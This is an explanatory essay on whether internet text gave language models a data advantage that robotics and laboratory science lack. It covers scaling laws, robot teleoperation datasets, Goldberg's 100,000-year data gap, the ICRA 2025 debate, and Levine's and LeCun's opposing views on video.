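# Was language a uniquely data-rich domain for AI scaling?

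## What training data does, and why text and physical data differ

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Its developers build a neural network, a web of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths. They run an enormous amount of existing text through it and adjust those strengths after each prediction to make later predictions slightly better. The model gains its knowledge through this process, called training. Around 2020, researchers established that these models improve steadily as they get larger, train on more text and use more computing power, or compute. Increasing all three is called scaling.

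Scaling has greatly improved language models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, leading systems pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine. The report also lists useful work by robots, such as household chores, among the things that general-purpose AI could not yet do. One explanation is that developers could cheaply copy text that people had already put online, but had no comparable store of robot movements or laboratory measurements. Researchers disagree about how much this difference explains and how long it will last.

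### One passage, many examples

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI estimates that a token is roughly four characters of English, or three quarters of a word.

Training on text doesn't require people to label the answers, because the text already contains them. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) describes how the training program takes a stretch of text, hides the last word, has the model predict it, and compares the prediction with the real word. With the sentence "She put the kettle on the stove," the model can predict "put" from "She", then "the" from "She put", and so on, which makes six predictions from seven words.

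Text yields a large number of training examples. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages linked from the forum site Reddit. The collection included only links with at least three points of "karma", a rough sign that other users had found them interesting. It contained 20.3 million documents and 22.9 billion tokens, and nearly every token could serve as a training example in which the model predicts it from the text before it. Reddit's users had already done the first sorting for quality, for their own reasons.

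### From predictor to assistant

This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which only continues text. A base model given a quiz question may reply with another quiz question. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on the later stages of training, explains that this happens because one quiz question usually follows another in the training text.

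Post-training makes the predictor useful, using smaller, chosen datasets or feedback. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model instructions paired with good responses and train it to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a reward or penalty, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward or penalty may depend on which of two answers people preferred, or on a program that checks whether a sum is right or software passes its tests. A procedure that determines whether an answer is correct is called a verifier, and some fields have much cheaper verifiers than others.

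Since early 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used, and less from larger pretraining runs alone. However, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a curve to each of several reinforcement-learning runs and found that the curve was steeper for models pretrained on more tokens (a correlation of 0.84). This suggests that more pretraining text also makes later training more effective.

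### Scaling laws

Researchers measure a language model's error as its loss, which is high when the model gave little probability to the token that really came next. A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts how the loss falls as data, compute or model size grows. For data, Kaplan and colleagues fitted this form:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^a

D is the number of training tokens, D_c is a constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens, and a is the fitted exponent, about 0.095. The formula applies when the model is large enough that only the amount of data limits its performance.

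A tenfold increase in data multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.095, which is about 0.80. A model with a loss of 2.0 gives the right token a probability of about 14 percent, as a geometric average. Ten times the data brings the loss to 1.6 and the probability to about 20 percent. A hundred times the data brings them to 1.3 and about 27 percent. Halving the original loss would take roughly 1,500 times the data. Because each further cut of a fifth requires ten times as many examples, the price of an example strongly affects how far a field can reduce its loss.

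That calculation uses old numbers. Kaplan and colleagues used at most 23 billion tokens, while the largest models now train on tens of trillions, according to Potter's essay *How to Train Your Robot* (2026). Later studies add a constant to the formula, a floor below which the loss does not fall, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) notes. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that Hoffmann and colleagues, whose 2022 version is usually called Chinchilla, found different coefficients, and that the fit can shift with model type and size. The general shape has held up better than the coefficients. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found no systematic departure from the Chinchilla curve.

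In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the exponent from two statistics of the text alone: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows, and how much a longer run of preceding text reduces uncertainty about the next token. Their predictions matched the exponents they then measured on two modest text collections. If the result holds more widely, the exponent is a property of the data, and recordings of movement may not have the same one as English prose. The same formula can at least describe such recordings. Generalist AI, a robotics company, applies it to them in its announcement *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*.

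### What a robot records

The most direct way to get training data for a robot is teleoperation. A person steers the robot by remote control through a task, such as putting an apple in a pot, while a computer records the camera images and joint movements. The recording of one attempt is called a trajectory, or episode. Such recordings are interaction data, meaning data that pairs what a person or machine saw or felt with the movement that followed. Researchers measure interaction data in hours.

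For each robot trajectory in *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), the system stored images fifteen times a second from three stereo cameras, two on tripods and one on the robot's wrist. It also stored the position and velocity of each of the arm's seven joints, the position and orientation of the hand, how far the gripper was open, and the command the operator was sending through a virtual-reality controller. Crowd workers later added up to three sentences describing the task.

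Training on a trajectory is much like training on a sentence. The model receives the images and joint positions from one instant and predicts the next movement, and the training program compares this prediction with what the operator did. Potter calls this method by its usual name, behavioural cloning. A DROID trajectory lasts about 17 seconds on average, so it provides about 250 such predictions, each with its answer included. That count overstates how much the model can learn from them, because the arm barely moves in the fifteenth of a second between one time step and the next. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley and co-founder of the company Physical Intelligence, told Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* that successive time steps are so strongly correlated that a robot's recordings take up enormous storage and probably carry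 little information for their size.

Text and robot data differ more sharply in how they are produced. Fifty people using 18 robots spent a year collecting DROID, which contains 350 hours of data, or about two weeks of continuous recording. The team counted 76,000 successful trajectories and set aside roughly 16,000 failures. A collector typically gathered at most 20 minutes of data in one place before moving the robot to a new one, where the cameras had to be positioned and calibrated again. *FineART* (2026) describes a newer collection of 1,718 hours, for which one team operated the robots, a second wrote descriptions of the recordings and a third checked a sample of them. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists the hours for some public robot datasets, the largest of which has 3,591 hours, or about five months of continuous recording.

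Operators can steer a robot in several ways, and each has drawbacks. Ye and colleagues describe guiding the arm by hand, which is precise but tiring, and hard to do with a heavy or mobile robot. With leader-follower arms, the operator moves one mechanism and a matching robot copies the motion. This suits two-handed work but usually requires hardware made for the particular robot. Virtual-reality controllers and phones work with almost any robot, but they add delay and are less precise. Potter adds that operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching and that, as he understands it, only a fraction of what they record is useful.

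### What a laboratory records

A laboratory data point has a prepared sample, a measurement and a label. Suppose a metallurgist wants a model that predicts an alloy's hardness from its recipe. To prepare a sample, she weighs out the metals, melts them together, cools the piece at a known rate and polishes it. For the measurement, she presses a diamond tip into the surface with a known force and measures the dent. She then calculates the hardness from the dent and records it as the label for that recipe and cooling rate.

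That work has produced one pair of input and answer. This is ordinary supervised learning, in which, as *Materials science in the era of large language models* (2024) describes it, training reduces the gap between the label a model predicts and the label in the dataset. Somebody has to supply the dataset's label, because a recipe for an alloy does not contain the alloy's hardness in the way a sentence contains its last word. A thousand more recipes without measurements would not provide it. But some instruments, such as DNA sequencers, produce long strings of letters that a model can train on much as it trains on text.

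### Five properties of a data source

Ye and colleagues arrange the sources of robot data in a pyramid, mainly by how easily people can collect more of a source and how directly it teaches a robot what to do. The two usually pull against each other. A comparison that takes in text and laboratory work as well needs a slightly different set of properties:

- Amount. Developers count text in tokens and robot data in hours, so any comparison rests on a conversion that people can dispute. For text, Potter cites a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI of about 300 trillion usable tokens.
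- Cost, in the sense of what one more example takes. For a web page it is a download. For a robot trajectory it is a robot, an operator, and somebody to put the objects back where they were.
- Variety. A robot dataset from 2015 holds 700 hours of a single task, grasping. DROID has half the hours and covers 86 tasks in 564 settings, and Khazatsky and colleagues report that training with it improved their robots' performance by 20 percent on average over methods that drew on earlier large datasets.
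- Whether the correct answer is included. It is in a sentence and in a trajectory. In the alloy recipe it is missing until someone makes the measurement.
- Whether the data shows action or only appearance. A film of someone tying a shoelace shows what the hands looked like, without the joint angles or forces that a robot would need. *EgoDex* (2025) makes this complaint about large collections of first-person video, footage from a camera that the person doing the task wears: they are easier to extend than teleoperation, but they typically lack matching records of the hands' positions in space. Text escapes the problem, because the words people wrote are the same kind of thing that the model has to produce.

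### What is in dispute

Both sides accept that developers found their text ready-made and that recordings of physical work have cost far more to get. They disagree about how much this matters and whether money and ingenuity can fix it. One side sees text as a windfall that no physical field will get; the roboticist Ken Goldberg has put the gap between text and robot data at 100,000 years. The other side thinks video of people, simulation, working robots and purpose-built scientific databases can supply the missing data. Generalist AI already claims, based on its own recordings and tests, that data no longer limits robotics. Part of the disagreement is over how much data robots need, which nobody knows. Levine told Patel that robotics may well need as much experience as language did, but that this is a guess. He would rather ask how much data robots need before they can start doing useful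 work and collect the rest as they go.

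## The view that internet text was a free corpus no physical field can match

People posted recipes, repair guides, film reviews and complaints about their landlords on the web for other people to read, and they spent their own time writing them. Training data for language models was a by-product, and the scarcity view holds that physical fields produce nothing like it.

In *Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose*, Wu (2026) describes collecting web text as passive, at a price that depends on storage and bandwidth, whereas a robot needs real time to record anything. "You cannot duplicate wall-clock time the way you duplicate bits," Wu writes.

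### Why physical work leaves no corpus

Physical work is hardly rarer than writing. But sending an email makes a copy of every word in it, while washing the dishes leaves no record of how a person's fingers moved or how hard she gripped the plates.

Robots already at work don't fill the gap. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) observes in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that industry runs thousands of robots around the clock and saves little of the data they record. Most of them weld or paint the same way all day, so their recordings would have little of the variety that made web text useful. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a newsletter post by an author who is optimistic about robot data, puts the number of industrial robots at more than four million in 2023 and makes the same complaint about them.

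Kevin Lu, an AI researcher, made a more general version of the argument in a 2025 essay, *The Only Important Technology Is The Internet*. Lu thinks the field gives too much credit to new network designs such as the transformer, which today's language models use, and too little to the internet, which supplied the data that made large models worth building. The internet was good training material for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. Huge numbers of people wanted to use it, anyone could add to it, and what they added ranged from easy to very hard. Lu leaves open what could do the same for reinforcement learning. If he is right, a field that wants to repeat the success of language models needs an activity that people will do anyway, in great variety, and that leaves a record, with paid data collection as the second-best option.

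Web text also remained useful as models grew. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robot-learning researcher Kyle Vedder explains that after developers removed duplicates, almost every newly collected page still contained something new, even if only a new kind of typo. Larger models therefore had more to learn and did not just memorise what they had seen. Vedder expects robotics to follow the path of language models, but he calls his field "science rich and data poor". Its researchers learned how to use an enormous corpus from work on language, before they had such a corpus themselves.

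### Goldberg's 100,000 years

In his August 2025 editorial in *Science Robotics*, Goldberg estimated that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a current vision-language model, a language model that also takes in pictures. The largest teleoperated robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings. At that rate, he wrote, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

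The editorial doesn't show the working. Goldberg refers to "commonly-accepted metrics" for turning tokens into time and cites a November 2024 post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, a company that is trying to close the gap. Ordinary assumptions come close to his figure, even with the images left out:

1. Wu takes 15 trillion tokens as a typical training set for a leading language model.
2. At three quarters of a word per token, that is 11.25 trillion words.
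3. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes that a decent adult reader manages 300 words a minute. At that speed the words take 37.5 billion minutes, or 625 million hours.
4. A data-year is 8,766 hours, so the total is about 71,000 data-years.

A reader who managed 214 words a minute would need almost exactly 100,000 years. The table shows how much the answer changes under different assumptions, including the 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and the 300 trillion that Epoch AI estimates for the whole stock of text.

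| Text | Reading speed (words a minute) | Hours of reading a day | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens | 300 | 24 | 71,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 200 | 24 | 107,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 300 | 8 | 214,000 |
| 2 trillion tokens (Llama 2) | 300 | 24 | 9,500 |
| 300 trillion tokens (text stock) | 300 | 24 | 1.4 million |

The choice of text affects the result much more than the reading speed, which can plausibly change it by a factor of two or three at most. Sawtell-Rickson gets 20,000 years mainly by starting from less text. His 100 million hours of reading cover a little over 2 trillion tokens, and they take 20,000 years only if his reader stops for about ten hours a day. Even the lowest of these figures is thousands of times the one year of robot data that Goldberg used for comparison.

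That one year is now more out of date than the rest of the estimate. It probably refers to the roughly 10,000 hours that Physical Intelligence collected in a year for its first model, π0, according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*. In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, published in September 2026, the roboticist Eric Jang (2026) estimated that robotics companies now train on tens of thousands of hours of teleoperation, hundreds of thousands of hours from hand-held grippers, and millions of hours of first-person video. That is 1 to 10 data-years of teleoperation, 10 to 100 of gripper recordings, and 100 to 1,000 of video. Jang gives only orders of magnitude and says that the mix varies between firms. The gap with 100,000 years is still at least ten-thousandfold if only teleoperation counts, but between a hundredfold and a thousandfold if video of people counts in full.

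Goldberg has also called the gap "100,000x" in the abstract of a talk at MIT. That matched his figure in years only while the largest robot dataset held about a year of data. As companies record more, the ratio shrinks but the number of years does not.

### What the number assumes

"100,000 years of data" means "100,000 years from now" only if collection never speeds up. Goldberg plainly meant it as a provocation, because the rest of his editorial is about how to go faster. Companies can hire more operators and buy more robots. If each operator records 2,000 hours a year, about 440,000 people, each with a robot, could collect 100,000 data-years in one year. That is an enormous project, but a large country could in principle staff it.

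The strongest argument for the scarcity view is how the cost of data grows. In *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*, Nick Lichtenberg (2026) reports Goldberg's point that warehouses in China and the United States already pay people to generate robot data, and that eight hours of this tedious work produce eight hours of data. Doubling the data therefore means roughly doubling the wages. Web text required no such wages, so the cost difference grows with every tenfold step along the scaling law. DROID collected data at a much lower rate than Goldberg describes, with its 18 robots averaging under 20 hours of recordings each over a year.

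Optimists do the same calculation and get a shorter time. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* aims for the 2 trillion tokens of Llama 2 and counts one useful token for each camera frame, at ten frames a second. One robot working without a break would need about 6,300 years. The post multiplies this by roughly ten, to allow for breaks and for seconds in which the robot learns nothing useful, and arrives at 70,000 robot-years. It then divides by a fleet of 1,000 robots, by ten for simulated data and by ten again for human video, which leaves 0.7 years and a cost of perhaps a billion dollars. The two factors of ten are guesses based on a few small experiments, and the post notes that their benefits may not add up in this way. Without them the fleet would need 70 years, so whether it needs months or a lifetime depends mostly on how much simulated data and human video are worth.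 Goldberg doubts that either simulation or internet video can be precise enough for handling objects. He adds that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, which is only about a third of his figure even if all of it were usable.

Both sums are also based on the assumption that a robot needs about as much data as a chatbot. Goldberg thinks it may need more. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that English speakers typically use about 20,000 words, arranged in a line, whereas the possible motions in space are "many infinities greater" in number than the possible sentences. CITRIS's *Robot butlers on the horizon?*, a notice from his own research institute, also reports that researchers expect complex three-dimensional tasks to require much more data than language did.

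But the number of possibilities is weak evidence. There are also too many possible photographs to count, yet models learned to recognise objects in them from a limited number of examples, because real photographs have a great deal in common. The better evidence is how much a model can learn from one motion about the next, and whether a grip that works on one mug also works on a thousand others.

### The debate in Atlanta

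Goldberg also chaired a public debate on the subject in May 2025, which closed the IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation in Atlanta, the field's largest research meeting. The motion was that data will solve robotics and automation. It concerned "model-free" methods, which train a network on large sets of demonstrations, without equations for how the robot and its surroundings behave. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published a written version of the debate, *Data will solve robotics and automation*, in the same issue of *Science Robotics* as Goldberg's editorial.

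Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT and Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech spoke for the motion. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University spoke against it. *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025), a roboticist's notes on the recording, explains that the organisers assigned the sides. Each speaker had three minutes to argue the assigned side, then moved towards a personal opinion during the questions. This probably explains why MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* has Garg recommending a hybrid of data and models. All six respected hybrid methods, so the debate is a better guide to the arguments than to how many people believe each one.

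Billard gave the most direct version of the scarcity argument. She said robotics differs from vision and language because real-world data is scarce, simulations are limited and tasks vary endlessly. She also argued that more data helps only if it contains something new, so scaling alone is wasteful. Park mocked the tedium and expense of having people steer robots through chores: "Come on, right? We cannot be doing this." He added that a robot that handles 99 percent of situations can still cause a catastrophe in the rest, as a self-driving car can.

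Rus replied that physics gives clean equations only for controlled settings, and that outside them robots have to learn from experience. To address the data shortage, her laboratory uses sensors to record volunteers' movements, gaze and fingertip pressure as they chop vegetables and pour liquids. She also disputed that robots should follow the approach used for language models, since newer kinds of network may need less data than transformers.

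Tedrake offered the closest thing to a test of scaling. His team trained a two-armed robot to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the team added demonstrations across several tasks, the robot began to recover from its own mistakes, an ability that engineers had previously had to program by hand. Tedrake compared this with what happened in language and vision when datasets grew. If useful behaviour appears with data on this scale, a robot may become useful with far less than 100,000 years of recordings. However, the result comes from Tedrake's own laboratory, and MIT CSAIL's account gives no success rates.

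Kaelbling's objection would apply even if data were plentiful. She said that without mathematical models, engineers risk building systems "that work, until they suddenly don't", and that safety-critical machines need something deeper than trial and error. Goldberg, by contrast, thinks data would be enough if robotics had it, and worries about how long it will take to get.

### The web still needed cleaning

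One reply to the scarcity view is that web text was never free, because most of it was useless. Vedder describes most scraped text as boilerplate, menus, error messages and other junk. He gives the example of C4, a widely used training set made from the text of Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies and publishes a large part of the web. C4's makers removed repeated three-sentence passages, cookie notices, placeholder text and similar material, which cut the text from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes, about an eighth of its original size.

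This makes the web a worse source than its raw size suggests, and developers have since put a great deal of effort into better filters. But they can write a filter once and run it over billions of pages, so each page they keep costs very little, and the pages they discard cost almost nothing to collect. A robotics company that discards a bad recording has already paid the operator for it. Language model developers could also use judgements people had already made, as Kaplan and colleagues did with Reddit votes, but no such votes existed for recordings of robot arms.

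The objection is stronger for the later stages of training. According to Vedder, from about 2023 laboratories bought carefully written answers from firms such as Scale AI and Surge, which employed educated English speakers to write them, and hiring and checking these people became the main limit on progress. Language companies therefore had to pay for every example at this stage, and they overcame that problem. But their models had already learned most of what they knew from free text, so they needed far fewer paid examples than a field starting from nothing. Vedder's own remedy for robotics still begins with large-scale imitation, the stage that free text made cheap for language companies.

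### An hour of reading and an hour of recording

A more serious objection is that Goldberg compares hours of reading with hours of robot recording, though an hour of each may contain very different amounts of data. Reading at 300 words a minute takes in about seven tokens a second. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* credits a robot with a similar rate, ten tokens a second, but only by counting each camera frame as a single token. The post says that a frame really takes up at least hundreds of tokens, and that it ignores the rest because neighbouring frames repeat so much. At one token a frame, 15 trillion tokens correspond to about 48,000 years of recording, but at a hundred tokens a frame they correspond to only about 480.

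Wu counts examples instead of hours. Dividing about ten trillion tokens by about a million robot trajectories gives ten million to one, which Wu reduces to 100,000 to one because a trajectory holds more information than a token. This counts each trajectory as about a hundred tokens. That number is plausible, but Wu didn't base it on any measurement, so the result doesn't confirm Goldberg's estimate, which is also 100,000.

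Measured in raw data, a four-year-old child has taken in 50 times more than the largest language models, mostly through the eyes, according to a calculation by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, reported in *Scientific American*. Supporters of the scarcity view cite this to show how little experience robots have. It also undercuts the 100,000-year figure, because the child collected all that data in four years. The child had advantages that robots lack, including a body and brain shaped by evolution and hands full of touch sensors, so four years may be far too few for a machine. But the example shows that hours of experience are a poor measure of how much a learner needs.

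Wu accepts that the world has far more video than text, but argues that video paired with the actions and intentions behind it is scarce. This version of the scarcity view doesn't depend on any conversion rate between reading and recording, so dropping the 100,000-year figure doesn't undermine it. Without that figure, though, there is no estimate of how long the shortage will last.

### Eventually

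Goldberg cites Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods given more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. "I accept that this trend will eventually produce general-purpose robots," Goldberg writes, and asks when. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a commentary on the Atlanta debate by an enthusiast for robot data, takes almost the same position, that data is "Eventually" going to solve robotics.

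So Goldberg's version of the scarcity view is a claim about timing, and he was still making it in January 2026. In *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, Goldberg and Euchner (2026) discuss why robotics has had no ChatGPT moment, and Goldberg expects steady progress, one application at a time, without sudden leaps from more data. Investors have bet against a long wait. Lichtenberg reports that they put nearly $12 billion into makers of humanoid robots in the first eleven months of 2026, more than twice the record set in 2025.

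Some of the people pressing the scarcity view have money at stake too. The executives who told Lichtenberg that robotics lacks data run Dexory, which sells the data its warehouse robots collect. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to put robots to work on narrow jobs, where they can gather data while they work. Ambi Robotics, the package-sorting company he co-founded, does this and has recorded 22 data-years. That is tiny next to 100,000, and nearly all of it shows packages, but it was enough to produce robots that are worth their cost in warehouses and call for human help a few times an hour.

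## The view that text is special because people had already done the thinking

Goldberg argues that robots lack 100,000 years of data. A separate argument concerns what the data contains, and would hold even if robotics companies had recorded all those years. Someone who writes a sentence has already looked at the world, decided what is worth mentioning and put it into words. A model that learns from the sentence benefits from those decisions. A camera records everything in front of it, and nobody has sorted the important from the trivial.

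Sergey Levine argued to Patel in September 2025 that people have already reduced text to "those bits that we as humans care about". He contrasted this with the view from a camera pointed out of the building at the clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A model that tries to predict everything in that scene could work on the psychology of crowds or on the ice particles in the clouds. Levine said a person could spend decades on such details without getting to the pedestrians.

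Three months earlier, Levine (2025) had made a broader argument in *Language Models in Plato's Cave*. He suggested that language models may have some humanlike abilities because they copied the results of human thought from what people wrote, rather than because their simple learning method resembles the way a mind learns. He called this "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". The models could then skip the harder step of working out from experience how the world behaves. Video models can't skip it, which would explain why they have lagged behind.

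If Levine is right, the success of language models is poor evidence that the same method will work on robot recordings or laboratory measurements, however much of that data people collect. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and others hold a related view. According to Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies*, they see language models as cultural and social technologies, not as intelligent agents on the way to general intelligence.

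The rival explanation is that language models did learn about the world indirectly, because predicting words well requires a model of the world the words describe. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a sceptical essay, lists the evidence that supporters of this explanation cite, such as high benchmark scores and the growing similarity between the internal representations of large models. Quanta Magazine reports a stronger claim by a team at MIT, that models of language and models of images are converging on a shared representation because their data comes from the same world. If so, video could eventually teach a model much of what text does, though the claim doesn't settle how much video that would take.

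Researchers at Harvard and MIT ran a test that supports Levine's view. They trained a transformer to predict orbits and checked whether it had learned the law behind them. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, it could predict the orbits but not explain them. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) illustrates the distinction with Kepler, who worked out how the planets move, and Newton, who decades later found the principles that also apply to cannonballs and tides. A language model doesn't have to repeat Newton's work, because it can learn his law from thousands of textbooks.

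### A kitchen video and a recipe

Suppose a model has to predict the next second of a video of a cook frying onions. Each frame is 224 by 224 pixels, the size used in *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and New York University. With three colour values per pixel, a frame holds 150,528 numbers, and one second of 30 frames holds about 4.5 million.

Most of those numbers depend on how the oil shimmers, the steam drifts, the camera wobbles and the cook's sleeve folds. Knowing that onions brown as they heat would hardly improve the prediction, because they barely change colour in a second. The model can do quite well by predicting that the next second will look like the last one.

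Now suppose a model has to finish the line "Soften the onions in butter for ten minutes, then add the garlic and cook until". It chooses from a fixed list of perhaps 100,000 tokens. To give "fragrant" a high probability, it has to learn that cooks judge garlic partly by smell. Knowing that garlic burns sooner than onions helps it predict that the garlic goes in after them. The recipe's writer left out the steam and the sleeve, so much of what the model can still get better at concerns cooking.

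Predicting words also differs from predicting video frames in how a model can express doubt. Yann LeCun explains this in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. Because the number of possible words is limited, a model can give "fragrant" 50 percent, "golden" 30 percent and "soft" 20 percent, and incur little loss whichever comes next. There are too many possible frames to give each one a probability.

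A simple video predictor instead guesses one value for each pixel, and its training penalises the square of the error. Suppose a drop of oil will land either on the left or on the right of the pan, with equal chances. The left-hand pixel will then be bright (1) or dark (0), and a guess of p has this expected error:

½(1 − p)² + ½p²

The error is smallest when p is ½, so the model predicts a half-bright drop on both sides, which can't happen. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that LeCun describes this result as a blurry average.

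Newer video generators mostly avoid the blur. Their developers add noise to real frames and train the model to remove it, so the trained model can start from noise and produce one sharp version of what might happen. This weakens LeCun's objection but not Levine's, because much of the model's training still goes into learning to render things like steam.

### How much video there is

If the amount of data were what mattered, video should have produced general abilities by now. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. Sampling one frame a second, with one token for each 14-by-14-pixel square, gives 256 tokens a second, or about 280 trillion in all. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens for the whole stock of text.

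Goldberg's figure of 35,000 years also looks too low. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) estimated that YouTube had about 14 billion public videos. ATL FM News gives a later estimate of 14.8 billion for the middle of 2024. If those videos added up to only 35,000 years, the average one would last 75 seconds. At an average of five minutes, they would add up to about 140,000 years, more than the 100,000 in Goldberg's data gap. The same article reports YouTube's statement that users upload more than 500 hours every minute, which is about 30,000 years of video every year, though some of it is private and some later disappears.

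Yet Levine said in September 2025 that video-generating models had not become systems that understood the world deeply and could do more than make further video. Midha and Song (2024) said in *Beyond Language* that Dream Machine, Luma's video generator, had trained on the equivalent of hundreds of trillions of language tokens and could reason about the world in various ways. Song was Luma's chief scientist and Midha an investor, so the claim about reasoning needs independent support. If the token count is right, though, Dream Machine had trained on as much data as the entire stock of text without becoming anything like a general assistant.

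Later video models have done better. In the same month as Levine's interview, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their video generator Veo 3 could do tasks nobody had specifically trained it for, such as outlining the objects in a picture and solving simple mazes. The user gives the model a picture and describes the task, and it generates a video of the solution. Early language models similarly proved able to translate and summarise, and the Veo 3 result shows that training on video can teach a model to do more than generate video. But the tasks were described in words, and the model had learned from captions as well as footage, so some of its ability may have come from text.

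### Training one model on both

Tong and colleagues tried to separate the two. Many models that handle both images and text start from a finished language model, which makes it impossible to tell what the images contributed. They instead trained models from scratch on web text, captioned images, video and recordings of robots moving around. The models learned to predict the next token of text and to remove noise from images. The largest comparison of training data was between a model trained on 520 billion text tokens and models trained on the same text plus 520 billion tokens of images and video.

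The extra data made almost no difference to language. On ordinary web text, the model trained on text and video predicted words at least as well as the text-only one. On a second collection that was less like the training text, the mixed models did slightly worse. This fits a Google DeepMind researcher's explanation, which Patel had relayed to Levine, that text reaches a model as meaning and images reach it as compressed pixels, so learning from one doesn't carry over to the other.

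Text clearly helped the models with images. When the team added text while keeping the amount of visual data fixed, the models drew better pictures from descriptions. Part of this gain may come from the test itself, because a model that understands a description better can more easily draw what it describes. But more general training also helped the models answer questions about pictures. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of either text, captioned images or plain video did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of questions.

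The navigation results are the best evidence in the study that video teaches something beyond video. The model received four frames from a moving robot's camera and a movement written out as text, and had to generate the view after the movement. Training on 50 billion navigation tokens plus 50 billion tokens of ordinary video worked better than training on 100 billion navigation tokens. With a fixed budget of 200 billion tokens, a 1 percent share of navigation data worked nearly as well as larger shares. Needing so little specialised data would help robotics companies. However, the study didn't test predictions that require much more detail, such as what happens when a gripper closes on an egg.

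Tong and colleagues also measured how each kind of data scales. For several compute budgets they looked for the model size and data amount that gave the lowest error:

| | Best model size grows as | Best amount of data grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Text | compute^0.47 | compute^0.53 |
| Images | compute^0.37 | compute^0.63 |

Dividing the second exponent by the first gives the exponent at which a model's data needs grow with its size. The result is about 1.13 for text and 1.70 for images, a difference of 0.57. The ratio of image data to text data needed therefore grows by a factor of 100^0.57, or about 14, when the model becomes a hundred times larger, and by a factor of 51 when it becomes a thousand times larger. The team calculated that a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths) would need more data and compute to learn images properly than developers now use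 for language.

Optimists could conclude that nobody has yet tested video properly. The result is equally consistent with Levine's view, since models would also need more visual tokens if each one carried less useful information. The team partly remedied the problem with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of a large network. In these models, text and images needed data in more similar proportions. The largest experiments used at most about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, less than a thousandth of what leading language models use, so the projection to a trillion parameters requires extrapolating a long way.

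People's descriptions had also shaped the study's "visual" tokens before training began, because by default the models saw images through SigLIP 2, an encoder that had already learned from images paired with text. On a test that required knowledge of science and culture to draw the right picture, models with SigLIP 2 scored three to four times higher than models whose encoders had learned only to compress and rebuild images. Models given raw pixels, with no encoder, drew worse pictures but came fairly close on questions about images, which suggests that a model can learn some of this without people's descriptions built in.

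### LeCun's four-year-old

LeCun, a senior author of the study, left Meta to found AMI, which builds AI for the physical world. He accepts that text has been easier to learn from. He told Manyika that he had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before text prediction took off, and that video proved much harder. But he interprets this difference in the opposite way to Levine. He thinks text carries little information, and that a child learns how the world works mostly by looking at it.

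LeCun supports this with a count of bytes, which *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces. The calculation starts with 10 trillion tokens of text at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. Each eye has about a million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about 10 bytes a second, so the two eyes take in 20 megabytes a second. Over 16,000 hours that comes to 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, which LeCun rounds to 50 times the text.

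LeCun has since changed the inputs. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him using 10¹⁴ bytes of text and a visual rate of one megabyte a second. That rate gives the child 5.8 × 10¹³ bytes, which he rounds up to 10¹⁴. The Next Web reports that he also concluded in a 2026 talk that the child and the language model have taken in about the same amount of data. Other estimates of what the optic nerve carries run from about 1 to 10 megabits a second, so even his revised rate, equal to 8 megabits a second, is near the top of the range.

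| Visual rate | Child's total (bytes) | Text (bytes) | Child ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|
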